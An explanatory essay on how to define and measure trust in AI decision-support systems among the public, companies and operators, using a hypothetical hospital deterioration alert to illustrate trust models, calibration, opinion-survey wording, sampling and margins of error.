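# Measuring Trust in AI Decision Support: The Public, the Company and the Operator

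## What trust, trustworthiness and reliance mean

A decision-support system gives advice and leaves the final decision to a person. A hospital's system may warn that a patient is getting worse, and an insurer's may flag a claim as likely fraud. The nurse or claims handler who accepts or rejects the advice is the system's operator. Trust in such a system is an attitude, the willingness to depend on it when the outcome is uncertain and matters. Operators may or may not trust the system, and the same is true of the company that acts on its data and the members of the public whom its advice affects.

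Psychologists, management scholars, engineers and philosophers between them use the word "trust" for a quality of the system, a judgement about that quality, an attitude and a kind of behaviour. A measure of one can be a poor guide to the others. To see how they differ, suppose that a hospital installs an alert that warns nurses when a patient may be deteriorating, and that 20 out of every 100 warnings are false alarms.

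### A model made for people

Most psychological research on trust in AI builds on a model of why one person in an organisation trusts another. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them.

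They traced this willingness to three judgements about the other party. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a manager may trust an analyst with technical work but not with a call to an important customer. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit in it. An example is a mentor who helps a protégé without having to. Integrity is the belief that the other party keeps to principles the trusting person accepts. Someone who consistently pursues profit at all costs therefore lacks integrity in the eyes of people who reject that principle. The three can vary separately. For example, an able and honest manager with no attachment to an employee may use that employee's confessed mistake in whatever way helps the company. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which influences how far they trust a stranger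 before they have any evidence about that person.

A person can trust in this sense without taking a risk, because trust is only the willingness to take one. The risk comes with the act, for instance when a supervisor hands an important account to a subordinate. Mayer and colleagues propose that the person compares trust in the other party with the perceived risk of the act (the possible gains and losses that have nothing to do with this particular party) and goes ahead if trust is greater. They give no common unit for the two, so the rule is hard to test, but it explains how a nurse with one fixed opinion of the alert could follow it for one patient and ignore it for the next. The outcome then changes the person's view of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity.

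Predictability, cooperation and risk-taking can all look like trust, but each can occur without it. A boss who always punishes people for bringing him bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but he isn't trusting the weather, because there is no other party in the relationship. The definition applies only to a party "perceived to act and react with volition", a condition that matters a good deal when the other party is software.

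Mayer and colleagues held that researchers have to measure the willingness to take a risk with a survey, and risk-taking itself by observing behaviour. A nurse who re-examines every patient the alert system has not flagged is monitoring the system, so she is not taking the risk, even if she says on a survey that she trusts it. Mayer and colleagues also held that the question "Do you trust them?" has to be followed by "trust them to do what?"

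### From people to automation

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed the research on trust between people to apply it to autopilots, process controllers and similar machinery. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, which comes one step before the willingness in the 1995 model, since willingness is closer to an intention. They use a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The behaviour here is reliance, which for decision support means following the advice. Lee and See separate trust from reliance because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect what an operator does. A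 researcher who defines trust as behaviour will mistake the effects of a busy shift for distrust.

Lee and See also translated the three judgements into terms that suit a machine.

| Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | A nurse's question about the invented alert |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the automation does, and how reliably | How often are its warnings right? |
| Integrity | Process: how it works, and whether its method suits the situation | Does it weigh the signs that matter in patients like mine? |
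| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it | Did the hospital buy it to protect patients, or to run the ward with fewer nurses? |

Benevolence and purpose match least closely. Lee and See acknowledge that automation has no intentions of its own. They argue that it embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may also attribute motives to it as it takes on human characteristics such as speech. The nurse's last question is about the hospital, so facts about the software would not answer it.

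### Where the links break

In their review *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Nature Reviews Psychology, 2026), Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish actual trustworthiness, the characteristics that make a system deserve trust, from perceived trustworthiness, people's impression of those characteristics. In the classic view, actual trustworthiness influences perceived trustworthiness, which leads to trust, which leads to reliance.

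Each of these links can fail on the invented ward. The alert is right 80 times in 100, but a nurse who met two false alarms in her first week may think it is right closer to 50 times, so she doesn't perceive how trustworthy it is. Her colleague has read the test results and believes the figure, but is unwilling to let any machine decide which bed she goes to next, so she perceives trustworthiness without trusting. The charge nurse trusts the alert and means to act on it, but three warnings sound at once and he can answer only one, so he trusts without relying. A nurse on probation thinks the alert is worthless but answers every warning because the hospital disciplines nurses who don't, so her record shows perfect reliance without trust.

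People's perception of a system can differ from what the system is because trust is inferred, which is the first of the review's six principles. Engineers can build a safe and reliable system, but they cannot program people's impressions of it, and people form impressions of competence and character quickly and from little information. Everett and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether people trust a system more when it explains itself, as designers have often hoped.

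People's stated trust in a system may be higher or lower than their reliance on it would suggest. Everett and colleagues cite studies in which people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, which may happen when they are anxious about new technology or see a high risk. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their judgements to a similar degree on the advice of either. Lee and See describe a 2002 finding that people said they preferred automated aids but were more likely to reject them than human aids. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which giving users information about an expert system helped to bring their confidence into line with its reliability, but had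 little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Moral dilemmas and 1990s expert systems differ considerably from hospital work, so a hospital cannot use these studies to estimate its own gap between trust and reliance. But they are reason enough not to infer reliance from a survey, or trust from a log of accepted warnings.

Calibration is the match between how much people trust something and how trustworthy it is. Lee and See picture it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against the automation's capability, and add two related properties, resolution and specificity. Overtrust lies above the line. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew failed to intervene when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust lies below the line, as among the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. In the invented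 hospital, where the alert is right 80 times in 100, a nurse who treats it as right 95 times in 100 trusts it too much, and one who treats it as right 50 times in 100 trusts it too little. Calibration describes an attitude and does not guarantee appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong because one can tell the difference. A perfectly calibrated nurse may not know which 20 of the 100 warnings are false. Mehrotra and colleagues found no single definition of appropriate trust in the literature, and note that it is confused with appropriate reliance.

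### Performance trust and moral trust

Nurses who agree about the alert's accuracy might still differ in whether they trust it. Everett and colleagues explain this by distinguishing performance trust, which concerns reliability and ability, from moral trust, which concerns whether the system is ethical and sincere. Performance trust drops quickly when people see an algorithm err, especially on a task they consider easy. Moral trust can be low even when performance is high. For example, autonomous weapons with better sensors might be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust their use in military strikes, largely because they see the weapons as less moral.

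A nurse could likewise accept that 80 of 100 warnings are right and still suspect that the maker tuned the alert to sound too often to avoid lawsuits over missed cases. Better accuracy figures would not reduce that suspicion.

How much performance and morality matter to trust depends on the system. In a preprint covering 20 AI systems, cited by Everett and colleagues, both were associated with overall trust, but performance was the stronger indicator for Google Maps and morality for autonomous killer drones. People seem to make a similar distinction without prompting. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), a survey of Africans, asked an open question about what trust means, without mentioning AI. One respondent answered that it means a person is good, honest and will do no harm, or that a thing is "safe and reliable".

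Researchers have not carefully separated the two kinds of trust. A widely used questionnaire on trust in automation includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" in a single scale, so people with quite different opinions of a system can get the same total score. Adding questions about purpose, in Lee and See's sense, does not necessarily help. Everett and colleagues point to a scale whose purpose questions cover only whether the designers made the system for the task at hand, so a system made for a bad purpose would still score well on them.

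The review's remaining principles are that trust varies with the system, the person and the person's interests. The role of interests has been studied least, though Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people are less likely to find an AI's unfair decision unjust when they gain from it. They want to replace the question "Do people trust AI?" with "Trust which AI to do what?" Mayer and colleagues asked nearly the same question about coworkers and managers three decades earlier.

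### Whether a machine can be an object of trust

Some philosophers reject the phrase "trust in AI". Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues this at length against a European Commission expert group that had called for trustworthy AI. He grants that a person can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does, but he argues that these three conditions amount only to a prediction. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him but have no reason to trust him, because his motive is wrong.

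On one account of trust, the trusted party must act from goodwill and be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. On another, they must recognise an obligation and be open to blame if they fail to meet it. Ryan holds that present AI meets neither condition because it feels nothing and cannot bear responsibility. When a lift breaks down, the people waiting for it are disappointed but not betrayed. Ryan also worries, on moral grounds, that calling AI trustworthy lets its makers and users evade responsibility. In his view, eBay users rely on the site's algorithms and trust the company. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* likewise treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. A heart patient interviewed for *Patients' experiences and perspectives regarding the use of digital technology to support* cardiac rehabilitation expressed a similar view unprompted,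 saying they would trust AI but "the intelligence is still coming from people".

*Beyond the algorithm* sets out the position of Simion and Kelp, who answer by dropping the requirement of a motive. They hold that being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and that an AI system's obligations derive from what its designers meant it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. On their view, goodwill adds to trustworthiness but is not necessary for it. The weak point is the step from function to obligation. Ryan could reply that an alert that misses a warning is faulty, but that only its makers have failed in a duty.

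Everett and colleagues argue that even if AI cannot take part in a relationship of trust, people may still treat it as though it could, and the evidence suggests that they do. Participants in one preprint found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". *Data over dialogue* (2025), which defends the objection for medical AI, responds to this sort of evidence that the way people use a word does not show that they apply it to proper objects. That is right, but the psychologists need only show that the attitude exists. The 1995 definition, too, requires only that the trusting person perceive volition in the other party. How much volition people perceive may depend on how someone describes the system. In the experiment behind *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), presenting the models as companions led participants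 to credit them with more mental capacities, so the introduction to a survey could shift the answers that follow.

The dispute affects measurement less than its tone suggests. Both sides accept that people rely on machines, so it doesn't affect counts of accepted and rejected advice. Researchers can also check performance trust by comparing a nurse's confidence in the alert with its accuracy, which is 80 correct warnings in 100. Moral trust is harder to check. If Ryan is right, the alert has no integrity to compare with a rating, so researchers could check the rating only against the conduct of the maker and the hospital. When asked "Do you trust the alert?", a nurse who is thinking of its hit rate may then say yes, while one who is thinking of the managers who read the log of her responses may say no. A questionnaire that asks about the alert's accuracy, and separately about the honesty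 of the maker and of the hospital, would be usable whichever side is right.

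## Deciding whose trust is to be measured

Researchers can make a question about trust specific by stating who trusts, whom or what they trust, to do what, and at what risk. *The Role of Trust in Safety Management* describes the 1995 model of Mayer and colleagues as considering the trusting party, the party to be trusted and the perceived risk. Mayer and colleagues also wanted researchers to specify the task.

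Leaving out the task can be dangerous. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) describe the Patriot, an American missile-defence system that ran automatically under human supervision. In the Iraq war of 2003 it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The operators had the time and the means to stop both engagements but didn't, because they had learned in training to trust the system rather than question it. Razin and Alexander blame the accidents partly on confidence built up by earlier successes. Those successes were good evidence that the Patriot could hit missiles, but not that it could tell them from friendly aircraft.

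The risk depends on the person as well as the system. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed 14 people about trust, and several associated risk with health or money. But one felt vulnerable even to the dating app Tinder's suggestions, which seemed to imply that the interviewee was ugly. Researchers who infer the risk from the field in which a system is used may miss what people fear.

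Five of the 14 also thought that trust arises only when a task is complex, meaning that a person can't easily judge the advice for themselves. This fits Lee and See's view that trust guides reliance when nobody can practically understand the automation in full. A nurse doesn't need to trust the hypothetical alert when she can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, but her trust matters when the patient looks well.

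### The three parties in the invented hospital

In a 2021 statement that Razin and Alexander quote, Kathleen Hicks, the US deputy defence secretary, said that operators had to trust the outputs of AI systems, commanders had to trust the systems' legal, ethical and moral foundations, and the American people had to trust the values that her department had built into them. Outside the armed forces, the corresponding parties are the operator, the company and the public. This three-way division is a working distinction rather than an established theory, and the invented hospital shows how it works.

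Suppose the hospital has 50 ward nurses. The alert reads each patient's pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and laboratory results from the electronic record. It sounds 100 times a week, with 20 false alarms as before, and misses 10 deteriorating patients a week. A nurse either accepts a warning, by examining the patient and calling a doctor, or rejects it, by pressing a button to dismiss it. The software logs the nurse's name, the time and the response. Managers use the weekly counts of warnings to decide how many nurses each ward needs, and the alert's maker has asked them for patient records so it can improve the product.

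The nurses take up two rows of the table because they have two separate things to trust.

| Who trusts | Whom or what | To do what | What they stand to lose | Evidence they can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public: patients | The hospital, the maker and the regulator | Notice when patients get worse, and protect their records | Their health, their lives and their privacy | Their own care, what staff tell them, the news |
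| The company: hospital managers | The alert's data, and the maker that wants the records | Show which wards need more nurses, and handle the records safely | Money and the hospital's reputation, if a ward runs short of nurses or records leak | Weekly totals, test reports, complaints |
| The operator: nurses, on the alert's use of data | The alert | Weigh the right signs for each patient | A patient's life, time needed elsewhere, blame for a wrong decision | The patient in front of them and the warnings they have answered |
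| The operator: nurses, on the hospital's use of data | The managers who read the log | Judge the nurses' responses fairly | Their standing or their jobs | Written policy, and what has happened to colleagues |

The last column matters because people who have seen different parts of an alert's record may disagree about it for that reason alone. In four weeks the managers receive figures on 400 warnings, while each nurse answers about eight. If the false alarms fall at random, about one nurse in six will have seen none, and about one in five will have seen three or more. Both groups may have drawn sensible conclusions from what they saw. The managers' figures give a steadier estimate of how often a warning is right, but the managers have not seen the patients. If they count only warnings, they also miss the 40 patients who deteriorated without one.

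Patients see the least. Research for the UK government's *Trust In Data* found that most people knew they were constantly producing data about themselves but knew little about how much, or what happened to it. Their views shifted easily with new information or a change of context. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Who Cares What the Public Think* (2022), which gathers British survey results, cites a tracker published that year in which 26% of people reported knowing at least a fair amount about digital regulation, and a 2020 poll in which 44% would not have known where to raise concerns. Patients like these could rate the accuracy of the invented alert if asked, but most would be guessing. They are better placed to judge whether the hospital has been honest with them.

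The parties need evidence for different purposes, so showing everyone the same evidence wouldn't solve the problem. Razin and Alexander argue that operators need to know what a system is for and when they can expect it to work, and have less need to know exactly how it works. The public may care more about whether it is fair. Razin and Alexander also warn that a notion of fairness chosen to satisfy the law or company policy may be unacceptable to the public or to operators, and may even put the public's trust and operators' trust in conflict.

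### Phrases with two meanings

"Corporate trust" can mean a company's trust in data or the public's trust in a company. In the invented hospital, managers who are willing to move nurses between wards because of the alert's counts have corporate trust in data. Patients who expect the hospital to look after their records have public trust in the hospital. One kind of trust can rise while the other falls. If the managers trust the maker enough to send it patient records, and the patients read about it in the newspaper, the managers' decision could well reduce the patients' trust in the hospital.

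"Trust in how data is used" can mean trust in how the system reasons from data to advice, or trust in what an employer does with records about the operator. A nurse may believe that an alert is based on the right signs but still fear how the employer will use the nurse's records in the system's log.

Airlines want staff to report hazards and their own errors, so aviation depends heavily on employees' trust in how their employer will use information. Antonio Cortés, a safety consultant quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, counts trust in a "just culture", where people can report an error without fear of retribution, among the strongest influences on whether an employee files a voluntary report. The Foundation has also written that passengers trust the right organisations to share the right information with each other. The trust of passengers, airlines and staff is therefore separate but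 connected. If employees stop reporting, airlines have less to share, and passengers are trusting a less complete exchange of information.

The word "operator" is ambiguous in aviation too, where it often means the company that flies the aircraft. In an informal poll during a Flight Safety Foundation webinar in 2020, some respondents said that their operator, meaning their employer, lacked a supportive safety culture. When a hospital uses decision support, the operator is the nurse rather than the hospital. Researchers in human-computer interaction usually call this person the user.

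### Three published schemes

The published scheme closest to the division into public, company and operator comes from military research. Balis and O’Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, start from the premise that armed forces can use AI effectively in decision-making only if operators, commanders, political leaders and the public all trust it. They divide trust into five "trust points":

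- deployment, or the purpose for which the armed forces use the AI
- the data that go into it
- the process that turns the data into results
- the output
- the surrounding organisation, which has to adapt if it is to make good use of the system.

Balis and O'Neill divide deployment trust further by party. Society has to be willing to allow the use of AI, the organisation to approve it, and individuals to work with the system. These levels match the public, the company and the operator well. However, Balis and O'Neill don't divide the other four trust points this way, so it isn't clear whose trust in the data they mean. A commander and an analyst could easily differ in how much they trust the same data. Balis and O'Neill's "data trust" also covers only what goes into the system, including false data planted by an enemy, and not the records that an employer keeps about operators. Their public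 is the society that permits the use of AI, rather than the people whom a military decision affects, although a hospital's patients can belong to both groups.

Balis and O'Neill also hold that the five trust points multiply, so zero trust at any one of them makes the whole zero. A retired French colonel's story shows what they may have in mind. When the French army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the parachutes. To restore it, the army made the machine's supervisor jump with a packed parachute chosen at random. Paratroopers who won't jump have a veto, however good the army's other equipment is. But a veto doesn't show that the trust points multiply, and Balis and O'Neill give no scale for measuring the five. Typical survey scales run from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7 and have no zero, so multiplying their scores would produce a number with no clear meaning.

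Choung, David and Seberger (2023), in *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance*, divide the field into governments, corporations and citizens because they are interested in who should keep AI in check. They place most of the responsibility on the corporations that develop and deploy AI, under pressure from government policy and citizens' demands. They use ability, integrity and benevolence as standards for examining relations among the three groups. They also note that people's readiness to trust depends on who or what is to be trusted. Someone who readily trusts other people may distrust Facebook and want the government to regulate social media, yet support the development of AI for social good.

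The framework of Choung and colleagues is conceptual and contains no measurements. Its clearest gap is the operator, since a nurse appears only as a citizen or as an anonymous part of a corporation. It also treats the company that builds a system and the company that uses it as one party, though the invented hospital and the alert's maker have different interests and risks. However, it treats government as a separate party, which is useful because patients who can't inspect an alert may trust a regulator to do it for them.

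Unlike the other two schemes, the one by Vereschak and colleagues is based on interviews with people from the groups it compares. Seven of the 14 interviewees develop or manage AI systems for decision support. The other seven are "decision subjects", people about whom somebody made a decision with the help of AI. Five of them had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to services.

Builders and decision subjects wanted different things. Three of the seven builders stressed openness about how their team worked, such as how it had prepared the data. No decision subject mentioned this in connection with trust. Builders also wanted operators to be able to question a system and explore its advice. Decision subjects wanted to negotiate the decision, and one complained of being treated as "statistics". Another decision subject did not trust decisions made jointly by a human and a machine,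 because nobody had defined who did what. Better software would not resolve this objection, because it applies to decision support itself.

Operators may keep using a product and rarely complain because they have no alternative. A company therefore takes a risk if it assumes, as one builder thought it could, that continued use and few complaints mean trust is intact. The assumption doesn't work at all for a rejected job applicant, who never used the product and may not know that it exists.

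The contrast between the groups is suggestive at best. Vereschak and colleagues recruited interviewees through colleagues, friends, events and social media, and four of the seven decision subjects had a background in computing or engineering. None of the seven had been subject to a system made by the builders in the study, so the groups may have had different systems in mind. Vereschak and colleagues deliberately left out regulators and operators, although most earlier research had studied operators. They also note that they studied systems that a single company develops, deploys and monitors, although several companies often share that work.

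All three schemes separate the people who build or deploy a system from those outside. The outsiders are society at large for Balis and O'Neill, citizens for Choung and colleagues, and the people subject to a decision for Vereschak and colleagues. All three also connect trust in a system with trust in the people or organisations behind it. They differ most over the operator, whom Balis and O'Neill include, Choung and colleagues omit, and Vereschak and colleagues define but do not interview. None has a separate category for the operator's trust in what an employer does with records about the operator.

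### Links between the parties and differences within them

The three parties influence one another's opinions. The interviewees of Vereschak and colleagues described operators who trusted a system because they trusted its makers, or because other operators had found it useful. Decision subjects judged a system partly by the people using it. Earlier research that Vereschak and colleagues cite suggests that patients who trust a clinician will also trust an AI system's recommendations if the clinician does. In the invented hospital, patients might therefore rate the alert highly because they like the nurses, and change their minds when a nurse complains about it. A questionnaire for patients should ask about the nurses separately, or it will be hard to tell whether patients are rating the alert or the nurses.

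Managers and operators can have different reasons to keep or abandon the same system. According to Razin and Alexander, operators tend to see technology as expendable, particularly if they did the job by hand until recently. Leaders often feel pressure for a programme to succeed, and may commit more resources to it after repeated failures. Managers also can't be relied on to know what their staff think. IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports that in its safety culture surveys, frontline employees often take a less positive view than senior managers. Safety culture differs from trust in decision support, but a hospital that asked only its managers how the nurses felt about the alert could likewise get too favourable an answer.

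Operators also differ from one another. For *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) interviewed ten people in defence and security about automated systems. Those in less senior positions, mostly on land, tended to speak of trust as handing over control completely, and one interviewee said he trusted something "because I'm told to". Those with more authority over their own work, such as pilots, wanted to keep control of the system and to know what to do if it failed. Technical and intelligence staff tended to reserve judgement and keep evaluating the system.

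Ten interviews cannot show how common each attitude is, and because seniority overlapped with branch of service, they can't show which of the two explains the attitudes. They do suggest that a hospital should record each nurse's seniority and role along with her answers. Otherwise, an average could hide the difference between a new nurse who accepts every warning because she has been told to and a senior nurse who accepts none until she has checked the patient herself.

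## Measuring public trust

Most evidence about public trust in AI comes from opinion surveys. In British surveys, the share of people who trust AI ranges from 11% to 66%, depending on which use of AI the question is about. Suppose the invented hospital surveys 400 residents of its town, and 58% say they trust the hospital but only 34% say they trust the alert. To interpret these figures, the managers need to know how the survey's subject, wording and sample affected them, and how large the error is.

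### Technology, maker, user or regulator

Pollsters can ask whether people trust the technology, the company that makes it, the organisation that uses it or the regulator that oversees it. In May 2026 the American polling firm co/efficient asked 1,566 registered voters which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. According to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release from the consultancy that published the survey with co/efficient, 59% chose none of them or were unsure, and Google led with 10%. Although 58% of the voters favoured more federal regulation, 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly. A hospital that hopes to reassure patients by citing a regulator's approval should first find out whether they trust the regulator.

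The largest international survey found similar differences between institutions. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. University of Melbourne researchers carried out the work, which the university and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG funded. People had high confidence in universities, research institutions and healthcare institutions to develop and use AI in the public interest, and generally less in government. In advanced economies they also had less confidence in technology companies. So the residents of the invented town might well trust their hospital more than its software.

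Some poll questions that seem to measure trust measure something else, such as whether people like a company. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, October 2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI firms. YouGov's own summary, *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, refers to negative opinions rather than distrust, and adds that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Dislike and distrust often go together, but people may rely on the products of a company whose wealth they resent, or refuse to give their medical records to one they like.

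A single survey question can mix trust in an AI system with trust in whoever runs it. YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026), a question for Americans from 5 October, names a specific task, answering questions about government services, and says that the federal government runs the chatbot. But someone who distrusts the government and someone who distrusts chatbots could both answer "not at all". YouGov could separate the two kinds of distrust by asking a random half of its sample about the same chatbot run by a private company. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) is less specific. It names the leaders of major AI companies but no task, so one person may rate their honesty and another their competence.

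### Naming a use

When a question mentions only "AI", one person may think of a chatbot and another of an armed drone. To address this, Gillespie and colleagues randomly gave each person one of four versions of their questions, and about 12,000 people answered each version. The share willing to trust the system was 52% for AI in healthcare, 45% for AI in general, 44% for generative AI and 42% for AI that helps managers hire and promote staff. Because the groups were large and randomly assigned, neither chance nor a different mix of people can explain the ten-point difference between healthcare and hiring.

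The descriptions may explain part of it. People in the healthcare group read about a system "used to improve the diagnosis of disease", which implies that it works. They also read that doctors use it to inform their decisions, so some of the 52% may reflect trust in doctors. Gillespie and colleagues also suggest that trust in medical professionals contributes. The invented hospital would bias its own survey in the same way if it described the alert as "a system that spots patients who are getting worse". It would be fairer to explain that the alert is supposed to warn nurses, that it is sometimes wrong and that a nurse decides what to do.

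Trust can depend even more on the task than on the field. The British figures in the table come from YouGov data on shopping, a December 2025 YouGov poll, Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), and a survey by the consultancy EY described in ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK* (2026).

| Whom or what Britons were judging | Share who trust | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI, to compare prices | 66% | YouGov |
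| Companies that use AI-powered services | 43% | EY, in ITPro |
| Government agencies, to manage AI-related data | 41% | EY, in ITPro |
| Companies that use AI, to protect people's data | 37% | Ipsos |
| AI in retail | 22% | YouGov |
| AI systems, to make decisions or take actions | 18% | YouGov |
| AI, to place orders for them | 11% | YouGov |

A shopper can check a price comparison in a minute and loses little if it is wrong, but an AI system that places orders spends the shopper's money. If people weigh trust against perceived risk, as Mayer and colleagues proposed, they should be less willing to rely on the system that places orders. Polls about AI that acts alone are therefore a poor guide to trust in decision support. In the December poll, 72% of Britons said they would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. Decision support is designed to leave the approval to a person,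 so many of the 72% might not object to it.

### Trust in the handling of data

The table's two figures on data are close, at 37% and 41%, though one concerns companies and the other government agencies. Neither question specifies a kind of data or a purpose, so someone thinking of supermarket purchases may answer differently from someone thinking of a psychiatric record.

Trust in how an organisation handles data can also differ from trust in what a system does with it. A patient in the invented hospital might be glad to have the alert monitor her pulse and still object to the maker's request for her records. In two of their sample items, Gillespie and colleagues ask how willing people are to rely on information from an AI system and how willing they are to share information about themselves so that the system can perform a service. They combine such items into one seven-item score, which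 is reasonable for comparing countries but would hide this patient's objection. The hospital would do better to report the answers separately, and to ask something like "Would you be willing for the hospital to send your records, without your name, to the company that makes the alert, so that it can improve its product?"

### Wording the question and counting the answers

Gillespie and colleagues define trust much as the 1995 model does, and offer respondents seven answers, from completely unwilling to completely willing. On the overall measure, 46% of people were willing to some degree, 35% were unwilling and 19% were in the middle. The report's summary says that 54% are "wary" of trusting AI, which is true only if the people in the middle count as wary. It would be equally fair to say that willing people outnumber unwilling ones by 11 percentage points.

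Fifty-eight percent of people considered AI systems trustworthy, but fewer were willing to trust them. More people considered the systems trustworthy in their technical ability (65%), a measure of performance trust, than in their safe and ethical use (52%), a measure of moral trust.

The share of people who appear to trust AI depends on which answers count as trust. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 American adults in March how much of the time they could trust AI-generated information. The poll's headline figure of 21% combines the 3% who said almost all of the time and the 18% who said most of the time. Another 49% said "only some of the time", and 27% said hardly ever. Including the 49% would raise the figure to 70%.

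A month earlier, a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist found that 35% of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 41% of Americans were willing to trust it. The questions differ too much for that 41% and Quinnipiac's 21%, little over a year later, to show that trust fell. Quinnipiac asked only about information, and "most of the time" is a demanding standard for a source of information, while being "somewhat willing" to trust an AI system is an easy one to meet.

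### Drawing the sample

A random sample gives every member of the population a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac approximates this by dialling random landline and mobile numbers. In Britain, Verian (2026) polls a panel whose members live at a controlled sample of addresses from the Royal Mail's master list. Verian says this is relatively expensive but usually gives better samples than a panel any adult can join.

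Gillespie and colleagues used commercial online panels and matched them to each country's population by age, sex and region. The share of graduates in the samples was broadly right in most advanced economies but tended to be too high in emerging economies. In India, 87% of the sample had a degree, and in Nigeria 78% did.

These samples affect the survey's most striking result. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI systems, against 39% in advanced economies, and countries ranged from 79% in Nigeria to 25% in Finland. Gillespie and colleagues found that the gap remained when they controlled for age and education. Those controls help, but only about 80 people in the Indian sample had no education beyond secondary school. These people all had internet access and had joined a survey panel, but they represent several hundred million adults, most of whom are quite unlike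 them.

The gap is probably real, at least among educated people who are online, though its size in the whole population is uncertain. If it arose only because people in some countries agree more readily with survey statements, people in emerging economies should also have reported more worry about AI, but they reported less (56% against 64%). Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may be more useful where, for example, doctors are scarce.

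The way a pollster recruits people can also skew the sample on the attitude being measured. YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask more than 1,200 British adults what they would say to the leaders of AI companies. YouGov says the participants were not nationally representative, because they had opted in to chatting with the AI. People who distrust AI enough to refuse such a conversation were missing. The invented hospital would make the same mistake if it sent its survey only to patients who use its app.

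### Stating the error

Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by chance. For a simple random sample, pollsters usually calculate the 95% margin of error as

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people in the sample. The margin is largest when p is 50%, so pollsters usually quote that one. For Quinnipiac's 1,397 adults it comes to 2.6 points.

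Quinnipiac reports a margin of 3.3 points because it includes the design effect, the increase in variance from weighting and departures from simple random sampling. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so the design effect is (3.3/2.6)², or about 1.6. The poll is therefore as precise as a simple random sample of fewer than 900 people. The margin for the 21% who trust AI information is about 2.7 points, so the true figure is probably between 18% and 24%.

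Other pollsters leave out the design effect. Veleonis gives a margin of 2.5 points for its 1,566 voters, which is the result of the formula for simple random sampling. With a design effect like Quinnipiac's, the margin would be 3.1 points. Readers who compare the published margins would therefore think the voter survey is clearly more precise than Quinnipiac's, although most of the difference comes from the method of calculation.

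For the invented hospital, the two calculations are

- trust in the hospital: 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42/400) = 4.8 points, so between 53% and 63%
- trust in the alert: 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66/400) = 4.6 points, so between 29% and 39%.

With a design effect of 1.6, the margins grow to 6.1 and 5.9 points. Because the same residents answered both questions, the margin for the 24-point difference depends on how many trust both the hospital and the alert. That margin is at most about 9 points without the design effect and about 12 with it, so the residents clearly trust the hospital more than the alert. At least 96 of the 400 must trust the hospital but not the alert, and the managers could learn a good deal by asking them why.

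The margin of error is a bigger problem for small groups. If only 60 of the 400 respondents have stayed on a ward, the margin for those 60 is about 13 points before any design effect, and they are the people who know most about the hospital's care. The formula also assumes random selection and covers only chance error. It omits bias from a leading description or from missing people who never answer surveys, and either could easily shift a result by more than 5 points.

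### Has trust changed?

To measure a change in trust, pollsters have to ask comparable samples the same question at different times. Quinnipiac University (2026) did this and found that 22% of Americans trusted AI information most or almost all of the time in April 2025, and 21% in March 2026. If both polls were equally precise, a difference of less than about 4 points could easily be chance. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reported a fall in its headline but described trust as flat in the article.

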